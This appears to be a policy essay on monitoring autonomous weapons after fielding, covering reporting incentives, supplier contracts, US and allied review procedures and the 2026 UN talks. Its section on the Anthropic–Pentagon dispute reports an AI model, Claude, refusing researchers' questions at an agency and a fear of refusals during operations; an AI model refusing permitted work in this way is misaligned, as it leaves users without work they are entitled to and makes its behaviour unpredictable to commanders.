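A platoon commander who reports that a drone killed a farmer may set off an investigation of the platoon. Writing the report also takes time during a week of fighting, and most of the benefit goes to others. If ten units use the drone equally, the unit that writes the report gets about a tenth of the resulting protection.

Crews may also see little reason to report problems when earlier reports have changed nothing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an officer in a Patriot battalion reportedly wrote daily reports about false missile tracks, and the tracks kept appearing.

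Even moderate silence does a lot of damage. In the invented force of ten units, 60 verified outcomes and an alarm at two errors gave a 54 percent chance of noticing that the error rate had risen to 3 percent. Suppose the units now hide half of their errors and record those strikes as correct. The analysts see an error rate of 1.5 percent, and the chance of an alarm is

$$1-0.985^{60}-60\times 0.015\times 0.985^{59}=0.23$$

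Some remedies take little effort. The launch station can fill in most of the form automatically, and whoever receives the report can tell the unit within a week what came of it, even if nothing has happened yet. Rewards are riskier. Ukraine's points scheme has no announced reward for reporting a wrong target, but a force that offered one would probably also receive some invented reports of near misses.

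### Why states classify performance data

An enemy who learns that a drone attacks farm trailers can park trailers in a field as decoys. States therefore have a good reason to classify error rates and the conditions that cause failures. They may also classify them to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

Goussac and Liivoja accept that states may withhold the results of a review and the technical details behind it. They suggest that states disclose how they carry out reviews, at what points in a weapon's life, and against which standards. This could build some confidence between governments, but it would not give engineers the technical details they need to repair a drone.

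The state has to decide in advance who may receive which facts for the repair. Otherwise a security officer may have to decide during the fighting, when refusing is the safest choice for the officer. Units also need a warning they are cleared to read. A warning such as "Do not use version 4.2 near farms" reveals something to an enemy who intercepts it, but much less than the images and error rates behind it would. The farmers, who are most at risk, will probably not be warned.

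### What the AutoPractices project recommends

AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark funded by the European Research Council, asked specialists how people can keep meaningful influence over military AI. It calls this influence "human agency" and defines it as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, decide on a response in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use. Feedback between users and developers is one of its main recommendations.

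The researchers surveyed specialists online between October 2024 and March 2025 and interviewed some of them. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sets out the eight themes into which they sorted the answers. They then held two workshops, one online and one in Odense, and sent a draft of their advice to the 21 attendees. The final toolkit, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), contains 54 sets of practices and draws on 49 participants, including lawyers, technical experts, current and former military personnel, and people from industry and civil society.

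The toolkit divides a system's life into nine stages. This table selects the advice that bears most on feedback.

| Stage | What users, developers and others should exchange |
|---|---|
| Before development | Staff share their experiences of working with AI, good and bad |
| Research and development | Users help design the interface, and developers document the limits of the training data |
| Procurement | Users tell buyers how much human intervention they need |
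| Testing | Users try the interface, operators' reports guide maintenance, and independent auditors check the vendor's claims |
| Training | Instructors change their courses when developers update the system |
| Political and strategic decisions | Officials learn what the system cannot do |
| Command and tactical use (two stages) | Units log targeting and malfunctions, and send their findings to the testers |
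| Review, reuse or retirement | A mixed panel studies the data and reports to decision-makers and developers, who retest after updates |

The toolkit also warns against applying lessons from one setting directly to another, and says someone should check feedback data before developers use it for an update. It acknowledges that users can rarely influence the first two stages if an armed force buys a finished product.

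The toolkit is evidence of what informed people recommend, but it does not establish what works. The researchers chose participants for their expertise, asked open and optional questions, and did not publish how many people supported each practice. Some proposals include a quotation from a single respondent. The published lists don't show how many participants had operated an autonomous weapon or repaired one after a failure in war. Kwik and Goussac both took part, so the toolkit's agreement with their work does not independently support that work.

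The project also assumes that the people involved mostly act in good faith. That is reasonable for a guide to good practice, but it doesn't address companies that hide faults or military units that delete videos.

### Contract terms that would help

Unlike the toolkit, a contract can be binding. It should first settle data rights, meaning who may read, copy, use and keep each record. The state needs to be able to read the weapon's log without the company's help, pass it to the legal reviewer and an independent tester, and keep it after the contract ends. The company needs permission to use field images for repairs. It will probably also want to use them to train products for other customers, and the contract should specify whether it may.

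The contract should require both the developer and the force to share information about faults. The developer might have three days to report any sign that the weapon could attack the wrong target, including signs from another customer's weapons. The force would send its engagement records in return. The clause should define a fault by its effect, because a company that is allowed to wait until it understands the cause can delay its report for months. It should also require the notice to list the affected versions and give a practical limit on use, which the 1991 Patriot message to crews lacked.

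Reviewers need access to engineers who can answer questions, and the right to order an extra test. The weapon's purchase price should cover both, because a reviewer with a small budget will ask fewer questions if the company bills for every answer.

The company should also keep the test images, the results and a working copy of every version it has released. If investigators find in 2028 that a drone hit a bus in 2026, they will need the 2026 software to replay the drone's image. The state should receive copies of all of these if the company closes or drops the product.

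Who pays for repairs after the sale affects how honest both sides are. One participant quoted by Nadibaidze wanted users to be able to demand changes at no extra cost if drift reduces human control over the system. Without that right, a force can be tied to a vendor whose product no longer works as designed, and may be billed for each fault it reports. Free repairs remove that reason to stay silent, but they give the company a reason to deny faults. The contract therefore has to name a third party to decide whether a fault exists.

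Finally, the state could agree to limit its claims for damages over faults that the developer reports promptly, while keeping its full claims over faults the developer conceals. This would make reporting a fault to the state less expensive than concealing it, though the agreement would not bind victims or foreign courts.

### Exported weapons

When a state exports an autonomous weapon, the buyer's forces see how it behaves, but the seller's legal reviewers may hear nothing. If the seller uses the same software, the buyer's records would help the seller too. By the earlier rule of thumb, adding 240 error-free outcomes from similar conditions to the seller's own 60 would lower the highest plausible error rate from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Every other country that has the weapon could also be alerted to a fault found in one buyer's records.

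Foreign users sometimes share their data. In 1991, Israel gave the US Army the recordings that revealed Patriot's clock error. But Israel was under missile attack and needed the error fixed, and the recordings showed no civilian deaths that it would have had to explain.

Export controls do little to fill the gap. The Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* argues that the leading arms exporters have no effective way of tracking when weapons from their country kill civilians or are used in violation of international law. The European Union improved its monitoring standards for exported arms in May 2025, but still does not require states to track such cases. The article covers arms in general, not autonomous weapons specifically. One of its two authors works for a group that campaigns to protect civilians, but the lack of an EU requirement is documented.

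Under the article's proposal, exporters would use what they learn to restrict further sales. That would protect civilians from buyers who misuse weapons, but it would also give every buyer a reason to hide its failures. A buyer that admits to killing villagers by mistake may lose its supply of drones. A partial solution is a separate technical channel through which the buyer sends the sensor image and software version but not the location or casualties. The exporter would still need other sources of information on civilian harm. Its engineers might also recognise an unlawful attack in an image, so the contract should specify what they must do if that happens.

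The buyer also has to review the weapon for itself. The AutoPractices toolkit advises governments to run their own tests and not rely only on existing results, even those from allies.

### Suppliers of chips and general-purpose models

Many companies that contribute to a weapon do not think of themselves as weapons makers. A chip manufacturer may sell processors through distributors and never learn that one went into a drone. If it later finds that the chip makes errors when hot, it can warn its known customers, but the warning may not reach the drone's maker. The best remedy is for the drone's maker to keep a list of every component by serial number and subscribe to the suppliers' fault notices, neither of which requires telling the chip manufacturer about any strike.

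A weapon's maker needs closer contact with the supplier of a general-purpose AI model, because the model's behaviour can affect what the weapon system recognises or recommends. The maker may adapt the model without knowing what the supplier trained it on. If the supplier then replaces the model with a new version, every product built on it may change at once. The contract should let the maker keep using the old version until testers and the legal reviewer have examined the new one.

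### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic has tested how far an AI supplier can limit military use of its model. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March under two laws.

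The Pentagon says it cannot depend on a supplier that decides what its software may do in war. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the Pentagon's evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and its fear that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Anthropic argued that the law required a finding of malice, which the Pentagon had not made. According to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026), Anthropic also says the ruling against it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

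The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal court in California struck one down and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

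Under the September ruling, a supplier may refuse a military use, but the Pentagon may treat the refusal as a security risk and exclude the supplier. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the Pentagon does not have to show hostile intent. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that treating refusals this way would discourage companies from building in safeguards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon could also treat a milder condition, such as a duty to report failures to the supplier, as a security risk.

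The Pentagon's worry about refusals is legitimate, whether or not the exclusion was justified. A commander has to know when software will stop following instructions, and a legal reviewer should see that behaviour in the test results.

The case provides less guidance on what a supplier may see. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. A supplier with no access to a deployed model presumably learns of its failures only if the customer reports them. Some reports did reach Anthropic, because the law firm says the company had resolved the refusals the court cited. The court also counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates as a means of influence.

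Both points matter for monitoring weapons. Fixing faults requires some way to update the weapon, and suppliers will be less open about faults if a customer can later cite them against the supplier even after they are repaired. A contract could reduce the first worry by letting the supplier offer updates that only the armed force can install.

### Protecting people who report without excusing unlawful acts

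Nadibaidze quotes a participant who wants a culture in which people report "issues, mistakes and errors without restraint". The same document calls for records that trace decisions to particular people and a process for imposing liability when the law is violated. Open reporting and legal accountability are both sensible aims, but an operator who knows that a report may be used as evidence in a trial will hesitate to write it.

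A force can protect people who report problems without excusing everything they report. Someone who promptly reports an honest mistake should not be punished for it, and prosecutors should not be able to use the report against the person who wrote it. Prosecutors could still use the weapon's log, the video and other witnesses. Civil aviation's confidential reporting systems work in a similar way.

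The protection must not cover deliberate wrongdoing. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to prosecute grave breaches, which include deliberate deadly attacks on civilians, so a state cannot offer immunity for them in return for a report. The state should also deny protection to people who knowingly break a restriction or destroy records.

In Kwik's drone case, such a rule would protect the first platoon commander to report a dead villager, but not one who read the warning, launched over the villages anyway and then reported honestly. A commander in that position has a strong reason to stay silent, and no reporting rule can remove that reason without excusing the launch. The force has to find such cases through launch records and random checks that don't depend on the commander's cooperation.

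Protections for soldiers do not cover a company engineer who finds that managers have left bad results out of a file. The engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may need permission to discuss classified work. The contract should bar the company and its suppliers from punishing an employee who reports a suspected fault to the state's legal reviewer, and it should name an official with security clearance whom the engineer can call.

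## Which national and international arrangements exist

An engineer who wants to report a fault needs an official responsible for receiving such reports. Most large armed forces have people who collect some information about weapons in use, but they mostly look for crimes, harm to civilians or failures to meet a technical requirement. The lawyers who approved the weapon may hear nothing unless someone thinks to tell them.

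### Who sees field data in the United States

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, concentrates on what happens before fielding. Its one requirement after fielding is that a weapon be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance because its software has learned something, to show that its safety features still work. Retesting gives testers new information, but the directive doesn't require units to send combat records to the legal reviewer, and bad performance by an unchanged weapon doesn't trigger retesting.

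The Pentagon's Law of War Program, set out in Directive 2311.01, requires units to report credible information about possible violations of the law of war. The reports go up the chain of command, and military lawyers see them on the way. In Kwik's clothing case, the platoon commanders had probably met their legal duties, so an honest officer could decide that there was nothing to report. A cautious officer would report the deaths anyway, but the lawyer who received the report would be focused on the platoon's conduct and might never ask which software version the drone was running.

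The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that want to buy them. The office reports to Congress every year. It could be a good place to collect evidence about autonomous weapons, because it has engineers and is somewhat independent of the users. However, most of its evidence comes from trials, and it oversees only selected programmes, so it may never review a cheap drone that a unit buys in a hurry.

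The civilian harm programme comes closest to collecting what a legal reviewer needs. It began with an action plan in 2022 and became a standing instruction in December 2023. Commands assess allegations of civilian harm, including those from outside groups, and are supposed to learn from them. Its files could show that one type of drone appears repeatedly in reports from different provinces. But an assessor tries to establish whether a strike harmed civilians and why. Unless the assessor also records the software version and whether the autonomous mode was on, nobody can use the file to trace a fault to a particular release.

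None of these published rules clearly requires anyone to send field data to the weapon's legal reviewers. Information can still reach them informally, and in a well-run service it probably does. But some officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, so reviewers can hardly rely on them to forward the results.

### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

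In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and give up its contractor support. The office kept its legal duties. With half the staff, it has to examine fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, and follow-up work on weapons already in service would be easy to drop.

American newspapers had already reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close both the office that ran the civilian harm programme and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained commands and studied past strikes. Congress had established the centre by statute, so the Pentagon could remove its staff but could not formally abolish it without Congress.

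The written guidance has moved the other way, at least in part. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision has new content on reducing civilian harm, an emphasis that a Pentagon spokesperson called one of the key updates. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but it is unclear whether the text reflects lessons from that war.

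Guidance on reducing civilian harm is only useful if somebody carries it out, and the Pentagon had planned to remove the people who did this full-time. The same doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously. If so, there is little combat data on such weapons for American reviewers to miss yet, and the Pentagon still has time to build the reporting system before it uses them.

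### The January 2026 AI memorandum

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 makes speed the priority and sets a goal of giving the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, because a statute requires it. American legal reviews of weapons rest mainly on Pentagon policy, so the waiver power might, on its face, cover them, though there is no public sign that the board has used it this way.

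Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and suggests that the memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The word "apparently" is warranted, because the requirement is still in Directive 3000.09, and a strategy memorandum does not change a directive by leaving out one of its phrases. Five months later the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would have made little sense if it were no longer in force.

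### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, to issue an updated directive within 90 days. It also tells the department to review the directive every year after that because AI is changing so fast. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September.

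The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, whose latest publicly available edition dates from 2018. Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. A later law requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. From those reports, Congress would learn which weapons are in use, but not how they behave.

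Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the revised directive, if it exists, requires on monitoring. The revised directive has to be consistent with the memorandum, so the memorandum gives some indication of what it should contain.

Some of the memorandum's hints about monitoring are encouraging. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. Read literally, this definition covers a good part of the monitoring loop. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days, including methods for sustaining high-security systems once they are in service. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wanted to stop suppliers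 from disabling software in wartime, but this requirement could also produce a government record of every material update, which would be very useful to legal reviewers if they were given access to it.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover everything from preparation and detection to repair and recovery, for both technical malfunctions and enemy attacks. The public text uses the term nowhere else and does not make anyone responsible for this work. The drafters may have cut a section and forgotten to remove the definition, or the section may be in the promised classified annex.

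The new memorandum revokes the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying framework, which directed agencies to keep monitoring their high-impact AI after deployment. It orders a replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. Whether continuous monitoring remains a requirement depends on that policy and on the new directive.

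### Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

These three American allies are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. Each has a standing procedure for this. The table sets out who does what, as far as public documents show.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre | Lawyers in the Department of Defence | A standing committee that advises the defence minister |
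| What triggers a re-review | A change in use or capability | Modification; autonomous weapons also stay under review in service | Modification |
| Who reports from the field | Project teams monitor AI; units report suspected harm to civilians | Units, through the chain of command | Units, through the chain of command; the ministry informs parliament about civilian harm |
| What the state publishes | Its review procedure and its AI policy | Its review procedure and its 2024 guide | The committee's role and the country's general approach |

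Of the three, Britain has published the most detailed policy on military AI. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, covers all AI, from office software to weapons. It calls for teams to keep checking a system throughout its life, because retraining or new surroundings may change what it does, and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that teams do this.

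Britain has a rule for monitoring and a rule for re-review, but the two are weakly linked. Engineers and project managers do the monitoring, while the lawyers at the doctrine centre wait for a change in "use or capability" before they review a weapon again. If the error rate of an unchanged drone gradually rises, the lawyers need to know, but they would hear of it only if the project team recognised it as a legal matter.

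Australia's guide avoids that problem in principle, because it treats a weapon's time in service as part of the review. A lawyer who is still reviewing the weapon has a reason to ask the units for data and doesn't need to wait for a trigger. But the lawyer has to keep asking about every autonomous weapon for as long as the country owns it.

The Dutch committee has the advantage of combining several kinds of expertise. The Netherlands has also shared its thinking with other governments in a joint working paper with Switzerland.

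None of the three routinely publishes completed reviews. Outsiders can compare their procedures but can't tell how many weapons each has reviewed or rejected, or whether it has ever reopened a review because of what happened in combat.

The record on civilian harm is indirect evidence of how much these ministries learn from the field, and it is discouraging. Britain has acknowledged a single civilian death from years of air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. American investigators often missed deaths in the same campaign, so the British figure probably reflects limited investigation. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public learned of their country's role only in 2019, from journalists. A commission of inquiry reported in January 2025 and criticised how the ministry had handled the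 strike and informed parliament. Pilots flew all of these missions, with cameras, after somebody had studied the target. A ministry that took years to account for Hawija would have at least as much trouble accounting for a strike by a drone that chose its own target and destroyed its own data.

### Expert meetings and good practices

According to a post by the law professor Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, only a handful of states appear to review weapons at all, and even fewer have published a review. Most of the world's armed forces therefore have no initial review to reopen.

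Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, France has issued instructions for its reviewers, and several other countries have updated their guidelines. Liivoja thinks the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons helped to cause these changes, but admits that it is hard to tell cause from coincidence. Liivoja has sat in those talks with government delegations and so has an interest in their having achieved something, which is a reason to be cautious about the causal claim but not to doubt the changes themselves.

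Britain and Australia also convened meetings of government experts from 2023 to 2025 to compare how they review autonomous weapons, which led to a set of good practices. The meetings are useful because the participants conduct reviews themselves. A reviewer from a small ministry can learn what test data a larger one asks for, and nobody has to admit publicly that a weapon failed. The March 2023 meeting raised the idea of telling users and their lawyers the approved conditions of use, a modest step that would fill a real gap.

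Good practices are voluntary, and no one visits states to check whether they have adopted them. The meetings therefore provide decent evidence of what experienced reviewers consider sensible, but almost none of how their governments act once a weapon is in the field.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is one of the few international texts to mention monitoring explicitly. Under the declaration, states should test military AI throughout its life. For self-learning or continuously updated systems, they should also use processes such as monitoring to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

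That sentence is useful, but it applies only to systems that change, so it would cover a retrained drone but arguably not Kwik's drones, which had their fault from the start. The declaration is not a treaty and has no inspection or reporting scheme. It still stands, but its sponsor, the government that did most to push others to follow it, has since changed its domestic policy and no longer plays that role.

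The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are similar in character, and fewer countries now back the documents they produce. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, in South Korea in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

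### How legal review entered the Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

Legal reviews started out there as a way of avoiding new law. According to Liivoja, the states that at first talked most about reviews firmly opposed any binding measure, so governments that wanted a ban distrusted the idea. Liivoja calls the conflict between reviews and a ban false, and that seems right. If states agreed to prohibit unpredictable weapons, somebody would still have to decide whether a given weapon was unpredictable, and they would do that in a legal review.

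By 2019 the convention's parties had endorsed a principle that largely repeats Article 36 but refers to each state's own obligations, so that countries outside the protocol could accept it. In 2023 the group agreed on what a reviewer should consider, including a weapon's technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target. It also noted cautiously that states could exchange good practices.

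### What the 2026 text says about weapons in use

The group spent 2024 to 2026 on a fuller set of "elements" for a future instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with a status date of 18 December 2025, was the starting point for the year's negotiations (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It asks states to take a series of measures before deployment and "as applicable throughout the entire life cycle". These are the ones that bear most on monitoring:

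- States should test and evaluate the weapons, with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".
- They should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.
- They should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without a human, including by learning in real time.
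- They must have effective internal ways of investigating, reporting and acting on incidents "that may involve violations of IHL".

A state could follow all of these provisions and still miss the fault in Kwik's drones. Simulations would not have included the garment seen from the fatal angle. Nobody had modified the software, and it was not learning. The deaths would count as an incident only if someone thought they might involve a violation. The draft shares this gap with the American Law of War Program because both tie reporting from the field to possible breaches of the law. The draft has no clause on collecting data about how fielded weapons perform.

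In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to drop the words that distinguish these measures from states' legal obligations, because the coalition wanted the whole text to become binding (*Box IV*, 2026).

The text then went through several more versions, ending with a revised draft on 3 September and the final report, all listed on the talks' page at UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining the September changes to delegates. "Material" became the standard word for the size of a change because terms like "substantially" were too vague. The meaning of "material" is also open to dispute, but the text now uses one word throughout. The chair also softened a demand that states ensure an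 understanding of these weapons. Because understanding is hard to guarantee, the text now requires that the weapons be capable of being understood.

According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Peru wanted to keep legal reviews of modified weapons, along with requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. Chile regretted that "explainable" had been dropped from that list. Traceability is the requirement closest to monitoring, because tracing an attack to its cause requires some record of it. But "traceable" could mean keeping a full log of sensor images or just a note of who pressed the button, and states will choose the reading that suits them. With a day and a half left in the talks, India observed that the measures for reducing risk had received less attention than the definition of an autonomous weapon or the role of humans, and needed more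 work.

In another United Nations transcript, Mexico said that reviews identify in advance the conditions a weapon needs in order to comply with the law, which is a good reason to keep them. The user then has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

### "Must", and what Türkiye took it to mean

By the last day, 4 September, the paragraph on legal reviews had apparently changed from "should" to "must". In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye lists it among the paragraphs that use "must". Türkiye said it could accept the word because it read it as only restating duties a state already has, so a country outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye, would carry out reviews according to its own obligations. The United States is also outside the protocol, and its delegation had stressed the day before that the text must respect differences in treaty membership.

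Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This is unsurprising as a statement about sharing between governments. It would be more harmful if companies began to quote it to their own governments, because a state's legal reviewer sometimes needs to know what was in the training data.

The chair also put on record that whether a weapon falls under the text depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. Under this interpretation, a force could not exempt a drone with several modes by saying that it was built mainly for remote control. If a commander chooses a category of target and the weapon picks the individual object within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken this definition, on which the other provisions depend.

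The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. The chair presented it a week later to the committee preparing the review conference, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and measures on accountability, but does not mention gathering data from weapons in use.

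Reactions at that meeting suggest how differently states will interpret the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute, but accepted the result as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia welcomed the report but said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

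### What the November conference decided

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the latest began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half its membership but not enough to open negotiations there. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year.

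The conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November, agreed on two years of further work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and that a binding protocol is one option. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

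Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both reactions are fair, since after more than ten years of discussion the parties have agreed to draft a text but have not agreed whether it will be binding.

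For monitoring, the content may matter as much as the legal status. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. A duty to monitor how weapons behave in service belongs with regulation, and interested governments can propose one during the two years. The existing elements already include reviews of modified weapons, so a clause on new evidence about unmodified ones would be a short addition. States that regard performance data as secret would probably resist it, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block it.

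Procedural disagreements kept the conference from examining how states implement the convention and the protocols they have already accepted. Nakamitsu found this disappointing, given that conflicts and civilian casualties are rising. The experts who start work on the new instrument will have states' own descriptions of their legal reviews, but very little independent evidence of how those reviews work in practice.

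## What a standing review body would need

A standing review body would report faults found in the field back to the lawyers who approved the weapon, a job that no military office clearly has today. Researchers have proposed parts of such a body, and civil aviation and medicine have run comparable systems for decades.

### Verdiesen's feedback loop

In a doctoral thesis, Verdiesen (2024) divides human oversight of autonomous weapons into three stages. Before deployment, people turn values such as lawfulness into requirements they can check, for example a boundary the weapon must not cross. During deployment, they observe whether the weapon meets those requirements, without needing to see inside its software. Afterwards, someone with the authority to pass judgement holds the people responsible to account.

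Verdiesen found a gap between the last stage and the first, where nothing ensured that findings would change the next deployment. In the thesis, these findings can come from a parliamentary inquiry, a court, an outside auditor or a supervisory body inside the ministry. A committee that reviews weapons under Article 36 would then receive the findings and check that the next deployment takes them into account. The committee would have to meet more often than it does for ordinary weapons, but Verdiesen leaves the interval to whoever designs a standard international procedure.

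In the thesis's example, a drone protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road, and it may attack people only if it is at least 99 percent confident that they belong to the enemy. It attacks three people behind a rock. A review of the mission shows that the software was 100 percent confident about two of them and 97 percent about the other. Auditors discover that it had applied the rule to the group's average, which was exactly 99. The developer has to correct the requirement, and the committee reviews the modified drone before it flies again. The flaw could be worse in a larger group, since with 20 people the same average would allow an attack on someone the software was only 80 percent confident about.

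Verdiesen calls this a toy example and says that the framework still needs validation. The committee learns only whether the weapon met criteria set beforehand. Verdiesen limited the feedback this way partly because more feedback takes more staff to answer. Kwik's drones could have classified every civilian they killed as a target with 99 percent confidence. To catch that fault, the committee would also need verified outcomes.

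### A register of approved versions

A committee also has to know which software is in use. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system of registers and machine-readable legal rules for all kinds of AI. Under AULA, a defence ministry would register each autonomous system, the state of its model and the officer accountable for it, and tie the weapons review to that registered state. Repeated checks would then test whether the system still matched the register. If the model had changed without permission, the system would lose some or all of its authority to operate.

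A computer can do such a check by calculating a short code from the software file, because changing even one weight produces a different code. A launch station could run this check before every flight. It would catch an unreviewed update, a drone that had learned something new, or an old version that somebody forgot to replace.

AULA also loads limits on area, duration and target classes into the weapon before launch. If the radio link fails, the weapon's authority still ends at those limits. An order withdrawing authority takes effect only once it reaches the weapon, so the preset limits matter most when communications are jammed.

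Kwik's unmodified drones would have passed all of AULA's version checks. The machine-readable rules would not have helped much either. A rule that permits attacks only on missile launchers depends on the recognition software to identify launchers, so it would permit an attack on a farm trailer that the software mislabeled as one. AULA could be a good register for a review body, but the body would still need people to find out what the weapons hit. Blycha and colleagues have left AULA's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, and their worked military example is a fictional search and rescue drone.

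### Aviation: separate reporting and investigation

Civil aviation separates the reporting of mistakes from the investigation of accidents. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and close calls confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The people who read the reports therefore cannot suspend anyone's licence.

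The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that establishes the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

The accident in that report is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the model. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then looked at the airport's records from October 2021 to December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reports 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters in that period. In 85 of those encounters, or more than two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200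 feet vertically. The data came from a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal.

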